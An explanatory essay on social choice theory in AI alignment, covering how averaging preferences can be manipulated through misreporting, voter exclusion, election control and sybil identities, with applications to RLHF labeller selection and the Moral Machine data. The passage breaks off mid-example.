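# Gaming the average: how collective preferences in AI alignment can be manipulated by choosing who counts

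## How preferences are averaged, and two ways to change the result

Social choice theory is the study of procedures, such as elections, that turn the views of many individuals into one group decision. The field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about the oddities of majority voting in 1785, and it took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Since the early 2000s, some AI alignment researchers have drawn on the same idea. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the values people want them to. People disagree about how a powerful system should behave, and these researchers doubt that its developers have any right to decide this alone. They would rather have the system follow some combination of what everybody wants.

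The simplest way to combine a group's preferences is to average them. A member can change the average by misreporting, which means stating false preferences to get a result they like better. Whoever controls membership can also change it by choosing whose preferences to include.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Before a group can have a collective view, someone has to decide which individuals count as members, how to find out what each member wants, and how to combine the answers. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. An individual who is counted as a member has standing, and the procedure for combining the answers is the aggregation rule.

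Baum's running example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to go from the people who ride in it. Only the occupants have standing, although everyone else lives with the pollution. A study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car's driving was programmed. The way preferences are measured also affects the result, even when only one person has standing. Suppose an environmentalist happens to drive fast. The car will speed if it learns from her driving, but not if it learns from her answers about how people ought to drive. Either version is easy to build, and its designer could claim to have found her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6 percent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Some of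 that spread comes from asking about different things, such as money and health, but he attributes much of it to the method of asking.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, gives an example of aggregation. Twenty-three voters rank three options as follows.

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
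|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to the next choice. C drops out first, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. Here the majorities form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the method discards the narrowest, A's win over B, and B wins.

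Baum objects to letting the group make these three decisions as well, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A group can revise its membership later, but the original membership determines how it does so. The designers of an AI system therefore cannot, in Baum's phrase, "let the AI figure it out", because the three decisions determine how the AI would figure it out. Baum takes the political theorist's version of this difficulty from Mahendra Prasad. This "democratic imposition problem" is that even a fair procedure has to begin with values that someone imposed.

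This weakens some arguments for collective values more than others. Developers cannot avoid ethical questions by passing them to society. People who believe that large crowds reach better answers need an independent standard of "better", since judging the crowd by its own opinion is circular. The fairness argument, that people should have a say in what affects them, still holds in a weaker form, because developers who consult the public impose less of their own view, though they still impose some.

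### Baum's taxonomy of manipulations

The 2020 paper treats the three decisions mostly as hard problems for a well-meaning designer. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) asked how people could exploit them. He counts any action that changes society's aggregate values so that the result suits the actor better as manipulation. He sorts these actions by the decision they affect and by whether they happen in design, when developers build the three decisions into a system, or in implementation, when the system measures and combines the values of actual individuals. His examples follow.

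| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | (none) |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change in how a system combines values as a change of design, even when a hacker makes it from outside. Less violent acts fit the same grid. Telling opponents the wrong polling day and refusing employees time off to vote both affect standing in implementation. Misreporting belongs under measurement because the member distorts the reading of their own values.

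Most work in social choice theory uses "manipulation" only for misreporting preferences, and Baum thinks the field has concentrated too much on the aggregation step. His own definition is very wide. It even includes a course in moral philosophy, which changes what students value and which he considers a good thing. Since the definition covers both good and bad manipulation, someone still has to decide which manipulations are bad. Baum argues that the standard for deciding this cannot come from the aggregate values, because it affects what those values turn out to be.

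### The average rule and the median rule

Suppose three people must agree on one number between 0 and 100, say the percentage of a common budget that goes to a park. Their ideals are 30, 40 and 50, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. The average rule takes the arithmetic mean of what members report:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

If all three are honest, the result is 40. If the first person reports 0 instead of 30, the result is (0 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 30, which is what she wanted. In general, a member with ideal *p*, in a group of *n* whose honest mean is *m*, can make the result *p* by changing their report by *n*(*p* − *m*), if the scale extends that far. Here the change is 3 × (30 − 40) = −30.

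In a large group, one person can barely move the mean by exaggerating. Among 1,000 people, a member with an ideal of 30 who reports 0 lowers the mean by only 0.03. But everyone has the same incentive to exaggerate, and many small exaggerations add up. If 60 people in a group of 100 want the number to be 60 and the other 40 want it to be 0, the honest mean is 36. If everyone in the first camp reports 100, the mean rises to 60, their ideal. The second camp can't lower it because its members are already reporting 0, the bottom of the scale.

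The median rule sorts the reports and takes the middle one (with an even number of reports, it can take the lower of the middle two). For 30, 40 and 50 it also gives 40. If the first person reports 0 instead of 30, the middle report is still 40. She can change the result only by reporting something above 40, which moves it further from her ideal. The same reasoning applies to a group of any size. If a member's ideal is below the median, a lower report changes nothing, and a higher one either changes nothing or raises the result. For a member above the median, the directions reverse. A member at the median already has the result they want. The median rule is therefore strategyproof, which means that no member can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

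The proof assumes that each person has one ideal point and, of two results on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. They are plausible for temperatures and tax rates, but less so for the size of a park, because a person might want a large park or none at all and see a small one as a waste of money. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948 and showed that the median is strategyproof under it.

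*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) covers rules that ask members only for their ideal point. It shows that if such a rule is strategyproof, treats all members alike and is efficient (no other result would suit some members better and none worse), then it is a median of the members' reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than members. Adding two fixed ballots at 0 to the example gives the list 0, 0, 30, 40, 50, which has a median of 30. Members still have no reason to misreport, but the designer, who chose the fixed ballots before anyone reported, has lowered the result from 40 to 30. In Baum's grid that would count as a manipulation of aggregation by design, which strategyproofness does not prevent.

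Conitzer and colleagues apply the comparison to people who score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. If she is right, entering 0 instead of 3 lowers the mean from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6 for any score she enters below 6. They assume her only goal is to bring the final score closer to 3.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

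Many choices do not lie along a line. People choosing among three candidates, or among three drafts of an answer, may rank them in any order, and then no trick like the median is available. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a result to this effect for voting systems in which chance plays no role, and Mark Satterthwaite reached it independently in a paper of 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a voting rule that meets these conditions:

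- it always names exactly one winner (the technical word, used in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, is "resolute");
- at least three options can win;
- members may submit any ranking of the options.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same member's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others submit.

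The 23 voters above illustrate the theorem for an ordinary rule, the Borda count, under which C beats B by a single point. If one of the nine voters who rank B first, C second and A third moves C to the bottom, C drops to 24 points, level with B. B then wins if ties are broken alphabetically, and the voter gets his first choice by misreporting his ranking.

The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof and nobody is a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule because single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings. For example, someone whose ideal is 30 cannot rank 90 second and 40 third. Under every other rule of this kind, the theorem shows that some voter can gain by misreporting in at least one situation. It doesn't show how often such situations arise or how hard they are to spot. Voters who know little about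 one another's preferences may find few chances, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on that ignorance, for the same reason that engineers do not rely on keeping a computer system's design secret.

### Removing members

Strategyproofness means that, for a fixed list of members, no member can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. It doesn't cover how the list was formed.

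The effect of removing people from an average is easy to calculate. Let *n* members have a mean of *m*, and remove *k* of them whose own mean is *r*. The total was *nm*, and the people who leave take *kr* with them. The remaining *n* − *k* members have a mean of (*nm* − *kr*) / (*n* − *k*). Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

(*nm* − *kr*) / (*n* − *k*) − *m* = *k*(*m* − *r*) / (*n* − *k*)

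How much the group's average changes when people leave depends on what share of the group they make up and how far their average is from the whole group's. If the two averages are equal, removing those people doesn't change the result.

Suppose five members have ideals of 0, 10, 40, 60 and 90, so the mean and the median are both 40. Someone who wants a higher result removes the two lowest members from the list. Those two have a mean of 5, so removing them raises the group's mean by 2 × (40 − 5) / 3, or 23.3, to 63.3. The median rises by 20, to 60. Choosing the members changed the median even though everyone left on the list reported honestly and the median rule is as strategyproof for three people as for five.

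Misreporting on the same scale raises the mean less than exclusion does. The member at 90 can raise it by only 2 points by reporting 100. If all three of the higher members reported 100, the mean of the five would be 62, still lower than the mean that exclusion produced without any false reports.

The median is not always more robust than the mean to this kind of change. It moved slightly less than the mean in the earlier example, but it can move much more in a divided group. If five people have ideals of 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90, the median is 10 and the mean is 42. Removing two of the people at 10 raises the mean to 63.3 and the median to 90. Removing members from one end shifts the median along the ordered list by about half the number removed, and the change in its value depends on the gap between neighbours at that point. The gap is small when opinion clusters around the middle, but when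 there are two camps of similar size, a few removals can move the median from one camp to the other.

Adding *k* members with a mean of *r* to a group of *n* members with a mean of *m* changes the average by *k*(*r* − *m*) / (*n* + *k*). Two newcomers at 100 would lift the five-member group's mean from 40 to 57.1 and its median to 60.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

By 2024, according to Conitzer and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had become the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their language models more controllable and aligned them with human values. Labellers, people who compare or rate AI outputs to produce training data, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which assigns each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual link between scores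 and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which appears in *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook hosted at Stanford. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers *y* to *y′* as σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). If the two scores are equal, this probability is 50 percent, and if *y* scores 1.1 points higher, it is about 75 percent. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the labellers' choices as closely as possible, then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

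The formula ignores who made each comparison. It assumes one underlying set of scores and treats disagreement between labellers as noise around it, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation. In the simplest case, the method averages votes. Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 60 prefer the first. The best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 in the first answer's favour. If 30 of those 60 are dismissed, the vote becomes 30 to 40, the gap becomes −0.29, and training pushes the model towards the second answer instead. Real training data are messier, since few labellers see the same pair and the reward model generalises across prompts, but the result still depends on who the labellers are. *Aggregation* warns that the outcome varies with which labellers compare which pairs.

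Baum's remark that AI systems based on social choice are uncommon and serve mainly for research was fair in 2024 for systems with an explicit voting procedure. But if training on many people's comparisons counts as combining their preferences, as it seems to, then systems based on social choice were already in wide use, and whoever recruited the labellers decided who had standing.

### Exclusion for stated reasons

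The exclusion formula gives the same number whether or not the people removed should have been counted, and many ordinary votes leave people out. Children are the largest group excluded. Baum reports that the usual reason is that they lack the intellectual and moral capacity for a reasoned choice. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and excluding them can change results because younger people tend, for example, to be more accepting of gay, lesbian and transgender people. Baum finds the exclusion arguably unfair, though he thinks it may matter little in practice as long as parents can vote, since they want their children to succeed.

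The organisers of an online poll delete bots for a different reason. A bot that votes on its owner's instructions gives its owner a second ballot. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under several identities, and Conitzer and colleagues note that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. AI systems with values of their own would be a harder case. Their owners could copy them until they outnumbered everyone else, yet Baum suggests that denying them a vote merely because they would win might be unjust.

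City elections commonly exclude people who live elsewhere because the city's decisions do not govern them. Courts apply a similar idea when they ask whether a party has a sufficient connection to a case, and Baum took the term "standing" from that legal test.

In all three cases the organisers can state the reason for the exclusion before anyone reports a preference, and the reason is about something other than what the excluded person wants. Someone who removed 0 and 10 from the list because they were low could not give such a reason. This distinction helps, but a determined designer can get around it. Baum observes that several criteria for standing may each be ethically defensible, so a designer can work out which one is likely to deliver the preferred result and adopt it. He gives the example of statehood for the District of Columbia, where the American parties' positions have coincided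 with their electoral interests. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of good faith when the person who chose the criterion could predict how the excluded would have voted.

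## Elections: adding, deleting and inventing voters

It is easy to change the average of five people by removing two of them. Real elections have more voters and often more options, and computer scientists have studied how hard it is for an organiser to get a chosen result by choosing the electorate. In this problem, called control, everybody votes honestly and the organiser changes the result by adding, deleting or regrouping voters or options. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) set out the problem and was published in a journal in 1992.

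Control also happens in practice. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) mentions parties that aim get-out-the-vote advertising at their own supporters, alleged efforts to suppress votes, and a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when the unhappiest students are away.

### The organiser's problem

The organiser favours one option, call it C, which is not yet the sole winner, and knows how every voter will vote. The problem comes in two versions:

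- **Adding voters.** Besides the registered voters there is a list of people who could still register. Can the organiser make C the sole winner by registering at most *k* of them?
- **Deleting voters.** Can the organiser make C the sole winner by striking off at most *k* registered voters?

Few organisers know every ballot in advance. Bartholdi and colleagues make the cautious assumption that they do, because if control is hard for someone who knows everything, it is at least as hard for someone who knows less. The assumption may be close to the truth in a small body. Hemaspaandra and colleagues remark that in a computer science department, most people know where everyone stands after much discussion.

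A voting rule is immune to a form of control if that control can never get the organiser the result they want. Otherwise, the rule is vulnerable if the organiser can always use a fast method to find out whether control is possible. A method is fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. The rule is resistant if the organiser's problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems such as planning a short round trip through many cities. A fast method for one of those problems would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

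An organiser can change the winner of a plurality vote, in which the option with the most first places wins, by adding or deleting voters. Suppose A has 40 votes, B has 35 and C has 30. To make C win, the organiser can register 11 more supporters of C, or strike off 11 of A's supporters and 6 of B's, which leaves both rivals with 29. These numbers are easy to work out because each ballot counts only towards the voter's favourite.

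Condorcet voting elects the option that beats every other option head to head, if there is one. Each voter's whole ranking matters, because a new voter who puts C above A but below B helps C in one contest and hurts it in another. The organiser therefore has to find a set of people whose rankings together let C win every contest. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that Condorcet voting is resistant to adding and deleting voters.

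*Anyone but Him* extended the analysis to approval voting, in which voters say yes or no to each option and the option with the most yes votes wins. It also gave the organiser a more modest aim, which is to stop a particular option from being the sole winner, whoever wins instead. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, did the same for range voting. In range voting each voter gives every option a score, say from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Since everyone scores every option, the highest total is also the highest average, and this makes range voting the election rule closest to the average rule. The results are the same whether the organiser adds voters or deletes them:

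| | Making an option win | Blocking an option |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Condorcet | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Approval | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Range | Resistant | Vulnerable |

No rule in the table is immune, and an organiser can easily block an option under all four. Rules that better resist other forms of control have the same weakness. Fallback voting, which combines approval voting with ranking, had the best record known among natural voting rules when Menton wrote. It resists every standard form of control except blocking an option by adding voters and blocking one by deleting them.

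Menton's own proposal, normalised range voting, has the same strengths and the same two exceptions. It also bears on misreporting. A range voter who wants as much influence as possible gives their favourite the top score and their least favourite a zero, whatever they really think, and normalised range voting stretches every ballot in this way automatically. The stretching has a cost. Take 15 voters who score three options from 0 to 2:

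| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 voters | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 voters | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 voters | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A wins with 14 points, against 12 for B and 8 for C. If the organiser withdraws C, the last four voters' ballots show 0 for A and 1 for B. The rule rescales each of those 1s to a 2, so B wins by 16 to 14. Under plain range voting A would still have won, because withdrawing a loser doesn't change the other totals.

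Regrouping voters can change a result even if everyone keeps the same preferences. *Anyone but Him* has an example with ten voters. Three rank the options A, C, B, three rank them B, A, C, and four rank them C, A, B. In a single plurality vote, C wins with four first places. Suppose the organiser instead splits the voters into two committees of five, each of which nominates one option for a final vote by all ten. One committee has the three voters who put A first and two of C's supporters, and it nominates A. The other has the three who put B first and C's other two supporters, and it nominates B. With C eliminated, A beats B by seven votes to three.

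### One number and many rivals

When a group decides a single number by the average rule, an organiser can easily work out which voters to delete. To get the highest possible mean after *k* deletions, the organiser sorts the reports and removes the *k* lowest. The exclusion formula in the previous section gives the size of the change.

Blocking an option under range voting is nearly the same task. Suppose the organiser wants to block C, and D is one of its rivals. Each voter's score for C minus their score for D is their contribution to C's lead over D, so deleting the voters with the largest differences shrinks the lead fastest. The organiser can count the deletions needed for each rival and choose the rival that needs the fewest, since only one rival has to draw level with C to block it.

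To make an option win, the organiser has to bring down every rival at once, and the same deletions have to serve for all of them. *Anyone but Him* proves that this is hard for approval voting, and a small case shows the difficulty. The organiser favours W, which has six rivals numbered 1 to 6. There are ten voters, and all seven options have five approvals each. Five of the voters approve of W and of various rivals. The other five reject W and approve of three rivals each:

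| Voter | Approves of |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 1, 4, 5 |
| R | 2, 4, 6 |
| S | 2, 3, 6 |
| T | 3, 5, 6 |

The organiser may delete two voters. W becomes the sole winner only if every rival loses at least one approval, so the two deleted voters must approve of all six rivals between them, with no overlap. Only Q and S meet this condition. Deleting P fails because the other deleted voter would have to approve of 4, 5 and 6, and no voter does.

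With five opponents there are ten pairs to check, but with 300 rivals, 1,000 such opponents and 100 deletions there are more than 10¹³⁹ sets of 100. This puzzle is called exact cover by three-sets and belongs to the same family as the round-trip problem. *Anyone but Him* shows that any instance of it can be turned into an election like this one, so a fast method for controlling approval elections would also solve the puzzle. The result carries over to range voting because an approval ballot is a range ballot with only two scores.

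### Hardness as a safeguard

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that computational difficulty might protect elections that no rule could make immune to control. This protection is weak because NP-hardness only describes how the work grows in the worst case as elections get larger. A particular election may still be easy to control, and Bartholdi and colleagues point out that if the size of elections has a fixed limit, an organiser can in principle try every possibility.

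The number of options often matters more than the number of voters. With three options there are only eight possible approval ballots, so an organiser facing a million voters has to decide only how many of each kind to delete. Manipulation is hard to compute only when there are many options. *Anyone but Him* considers automated decisions of this kind, such as combining rankings of web pages, with thousands or millions of candidates. That difficulty does not protect a city choosing among four candidates for mayor.

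An organiser may also settle for a plan that is good but not the best. In the example with W, the organiser could always delete the voter who approves of the most rivals that have not yet lost an approval. That could mean deleting P, then Q, then R. Every rival has then lost an approval and W wins, though two deletions would have been enough. For tied elections of this kind, in which each opponent approves of three rivals, a standard result on covering problems guarantees that this shortcut never needs more than 11/6 times the smallest possible number of deletions. If that smallest number is 100, the difficulty of finding the best plan protects the election only when the organiser can make at least 100 deletions but fewer than 184.

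*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) studies organisers who combine adding, deleting and bribing voters. It shows that a voting rule that is vulnerable to one basic form of control and immune to another is vulnerable to the two combined. Bribing a voter is much like deleting that voter and adding another in their place. Deleting and adding together move an average further than either does alone. If five people report 0, 10, 40, 60 and 90, their mean is 40. Deleting the person at 0 raises it to 50, and so does adding a person at 100. Doing both raises it to 60.

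Finally, computational hardness only makes it difficult to find a plan for manipulating the election. An organiser who removes a district full of opponents from the electoral roll may succeed without solving the computational problem.

### Voting under several names

So far, only the organiser could add voters, and all of them were real people. On the internet, a voter can invent more by opening extra accounts. Suppose the person at 90 in the five-person example above opens two extra accounts and reports 90 from each. The median moves from 40 to 60, so the median rule is not false-name-proof, even though it is strategyproof.

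In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer calls a voting rule anonymity-proof if nobody gains by casting extra votes or by staying at home. He considers rules that may use chance and that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and shows that the anonymity-proof ones all have the same form. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every vote ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the votes disagree, the rule tosses a fair coin between the two.

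With two options, a short argument shows why. Suppose A and B each have at least one supporter. If one more vote for A raised A's chance of winning, a supporter of A would cast it under a false name. If one more vote for A lowered A's chance, the last supporter to arrive would do better to stay at home. So A's chance cannot depend on how many supporters it has, and the same is true of B. When each has exactly one supporter, treating the options equally gives them equal chances, so their chances must also be equal when 999 people support A and one supports B.

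The more options there are, the less often a unanimous favourite wins. With ten options, it wins only when it is one of the two drawn, which happens one time in five, even if the rule never uses its purely random branch. Adding one voter whose ranking is the exact reverse of everybody else's would reduce its chance to one in ten, the same as for every other option.

Voters also gain nothing by misreporting under these rules, since a false ranking of the two options drawn can only help the one the voter likes less. The rules pass both tests, but only because they barely respond to how many voters support each option, and most people want a vote to reflect that. The theorem assumes that creating an extra identity takes no money or effort. If it takes some, a rule can respond a little to the number of supporters without making false names worthwhile.

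### Larger majorities against the status quo

Another approach is to treat the status quo as a special option that is always available, as *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) does. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) use it as the fallback when some votes may come from sybils, which are false identities that a person runs in addition to their own. They want a rule that provides both safety, meaning that sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness, meaning that the genuine voters can still change it against the will of the sybils.

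Suppose a community casts 1,000 votes on a proposal and believes that at most 100 come from sybils. In the worst case for safety, there are 100 sybils and they all vote for the proposal. A majority of the 900 genuine voters is more than 450, so the proposal should pass only if it gets more than 450 + 100 = 550 votes. At exactly 550, the genuine voters could be evenly split, but 551 votes must include at least 451 genuine ones.

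In general, let σ be the share of sybils among all votes. The required share of all votes is the sybils plus half of the rest:

σ + (1 − σ) / 2 = 1/2 + σ/2

A simple majority thus goes up by half the assumed share of sybils, and Shahaf and colleagues show that no lower threshold is safe.

The threshold also applies when the sybils vote against the proposal. The genuine voters then have to supply all 551 votes themselves, which takes just over 61 percent of the 900. The general formula for their share is (1/2 + σ/2) / (1 − σ), and it rises quickly:

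| Assumed share of sybils | Share of all votes needed: more than | Share of genuine voters needed if all sybils oppose: more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

When sybils make up one third of voters, the rule is still safe, but it loses liveness because even a unanimous genuine electorate can't pass anything the sybils oppose.

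Because there are only two options, no voter gains by misreporting their preference. The rule stops false names from forcing a change through, but not from blocking one. If 540 of the 900 genuine voters (60 percent) support a proposal, an opponent who runs 100 sybils can still defeat it. Supporters of the status quo therefore have a reason to invent voters. Shahaf and colleagues define safety so that keeping the status quo always counts as safe, even if most genuine voters want a change. That is reasonable for a constitution, but less so if the status quo is doing harm or if an unfair electorate produced it.

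*Safe Voting* (2020) shows that the same rule can be described more simply as an ordinary majority vote after adding as many virtual votes for the status quo as there might be sybils. In the example, this brings the total to 1,100 votes, so the proposal needs more than 550. The virtual votes resemble the fixed ballots in Moulin's median rules, and here too the designer chooses their number before anyone votes.

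Shahaf and colleagues adapt the median rule for numerical questions. Suppose a community's membership fee is 30, and eleven people report the fee they would like: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 100. Up to two of the reports may be false. The median is 55, so the group seems to want an increase. The rule deletes the two highest reports, as if both came from sybils, and takes the median of the other nine, which is 50. This is still above 30, so the fee rises to 50. If the fee had been 52, the second median would have been below it and the fee would not have changed. For a proposed decrease, the rule deletes the lowest reports instead. The method needs a current value to start from. Shahaf and colleagues say they have no answer for a group setting a number for the first time, because a single sybil can shift the median and nobody can tell in which direction.

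### A known list or a known bound

These rules are only as good as the estimate of σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random, checking whether each is genuine, for instance on Facebook, and adding a margin of safety. The margin allows for an unlucky sample, but not for false profiles that pass the check or accounts opened after the check. If 200 of the 1,000 votes come from sybils and the community still assumes 100, a proposal can pass with 551 votes even though only 351 of the 800 genuine voters, or 44 percent, support it.

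The guarantee of liveness up to one third also assumes that every genuine voter votes. Sybils always vote, because their owner created them to do so, but genuine voters often do not. Suppose 450 of the 900 genuine voters take part, along with all 100 sybils. The sybils then cast 18 percent of the ballots. If the community keeps the threshold of 55 percent, a proposal needs 303 of the 550 ballots to pass. With the sybils' support, it needs only 203 votes from genuine voters, or 45 percent of those who took part. Raising the threshold to 59 percent restores safety among the genuine voters who took part, but sybils who oppose a change can then block it unless more than 72 percent of those voters support it. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* (Meir, Talmon and colleagues, 2022) studies this trade-off between safety and liveness, and extends the method of adding virtual votes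 to other voting rules.

The theory of control starts from two lists, the voters who are registered and those who could be, though it does not need an estimate of this kind. Deleting a bot and deleting a citizen are the same operation in the model. We can call one of them an abuse only if someone has already decided who is entitled to vote. The sybil-resilient rules likewise start from a division between genuine voters and sybils, which is clear enough when one person runs ten accounts but much less clear for something like a copied digital mind.

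The same gap appears in recent work that applies social choice theory to AI. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose collective decisions at every stage of building an AI system, from whether to build it to how it behaves in use. They count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, which can mean the public at large. But they acknowledge that finding marginalised stakeholders and giving them real power takes institutional work that a formal framework can help evaluate but cannot replace. They also expect that groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set them. Someone would have to choose the council's members, which raises the same difficulty Baum found in a vote on who may vote.

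## The Moral Machine: averaging the judgements of volunteers

Participants in the Moral Machine selected themselves by visiting its website. The site showed them a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Each session had thirteen scenarios, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each.

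*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

### Who took part

More than 2.3 million people took part, according to Awad and colleagues, but they were not a cross-section of the world. They needed an internet connection, and the site was available in only ten languages. Of the users who gave their demographic details, 27 percent were women. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the smallest national sample had 101 people and the largest had 448,125. If every participant counts equally, the country with the largest sample has more than 4,400 times the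 weight of the country with the smallest. That gap partly reflects population and presumably also where people heard about the site.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected, but offer some evidence that the answers still reflect something real about each country. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States on a separate values survey, the more its Moral Machine answers tend to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This doesn't make the worldwide total representative. The countries fell into three clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in the one that includes Latin America.

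Differences within the sample were milder. None of six personal characteristics (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both leaned towards sparing women, for example, though women did so more strongly. So a sample with equal numbers of men and women would probably have produced the same nine preferences, with somewhat different strengths.

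The form of the question may matter as much as the sample. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that people appeared to want lives treated unequally because the site forced them to choose between two groups of victims. In Baum's terms, this is a problem of measurement, so recruiting different volunteers would not fix it.

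### From clicks to a decision rule

The site was originally built to study how people judge such cases. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used its data to build a system that could make the decisions. They built it in four steps from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 participants, about 14 per participant.

1. They described every outcome by a list of 23 numbers, called features. Twenty of these count the characters of each type, such as girls, male athletes and dogs. The others record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
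2. They fitted a preference vector to each participant, which is a list of 23 weights, one per feature. Multiplying each feature of an outcome *x* by its weight and adding up the products gives the outcome's score, written *w*·*x*. The model takes the probability that the participant prefers *x* to *z* to be Φ(*w*·*x* − *w*·*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 84 percent. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the participant's actual choices most probable.
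3. They averaged the vectors of all the participants, weight by weight.
4. Faced with a new dilemma, the system scores each available outcome with the averaged vector and picks the highest.

The second step resembles the fitting of a reward model, except that each participant has a separate model until the averaging.

Removing one participant can reverse a decision even when all the participants lean the same way. Suppose a car can save either three adults or two children, and each group is described only by its number of people and number of children. Three participants all give a weight of 1 to each person. The first gives a child an extra weight of 1 and the other two give 0.2, for an average of 0.467. The adults score 3 and the children score 2 + 2 × 0.467 = 2.93, so the car saves the adults. If someone removes one of the last two participants, the average extra weight rises to 0.6, the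 children score 3.2, and the car saves them instead. So although men and women, and rich and poor, agree on the direction of each preference, the choice of sample can still change the decision, because many dilemmas set one preference against another and the outcome depends on their relative strength.

### A majority and a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) asked in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* how a minority fares under this method. Their model has two groups, a minority that makes up a share α of the population, less than half, and a majority that makes up the rest. Everyone within a group has the same preference vector. Real groups are less uniform, but this assumption makes it easier to see the effect of the averaging itself. Participants report their vectors directly instead of answering questions, and every vector has length 1. Feffer (2023) explains in a plain-language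 summary of the paper that the fixed length prevents any one person from having undue influence.

The measure is the share of disputed cases that the minority wins. A case is a pair of outcomes, and it is disputed if the two groups prefer different ones. Each group's preference vector can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. The difference between the features of two outcomes is also an arrow, and a group prefers the first outcome if this arrow lies within 90 degrees of the group's own. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so two groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree in φ/180 of all cases. The averaged arrow lies between the groups' arrows, so the minority wins whenever the average and the majority favour different outcomes. If the averaged arrow is δ degrees from the majority's, this happens in δ/180 of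 all cases, and the minority's share of disputes is therefore δ/φ.

Let the majority's vector be (1, 0), and let the minority make up 30 percent.

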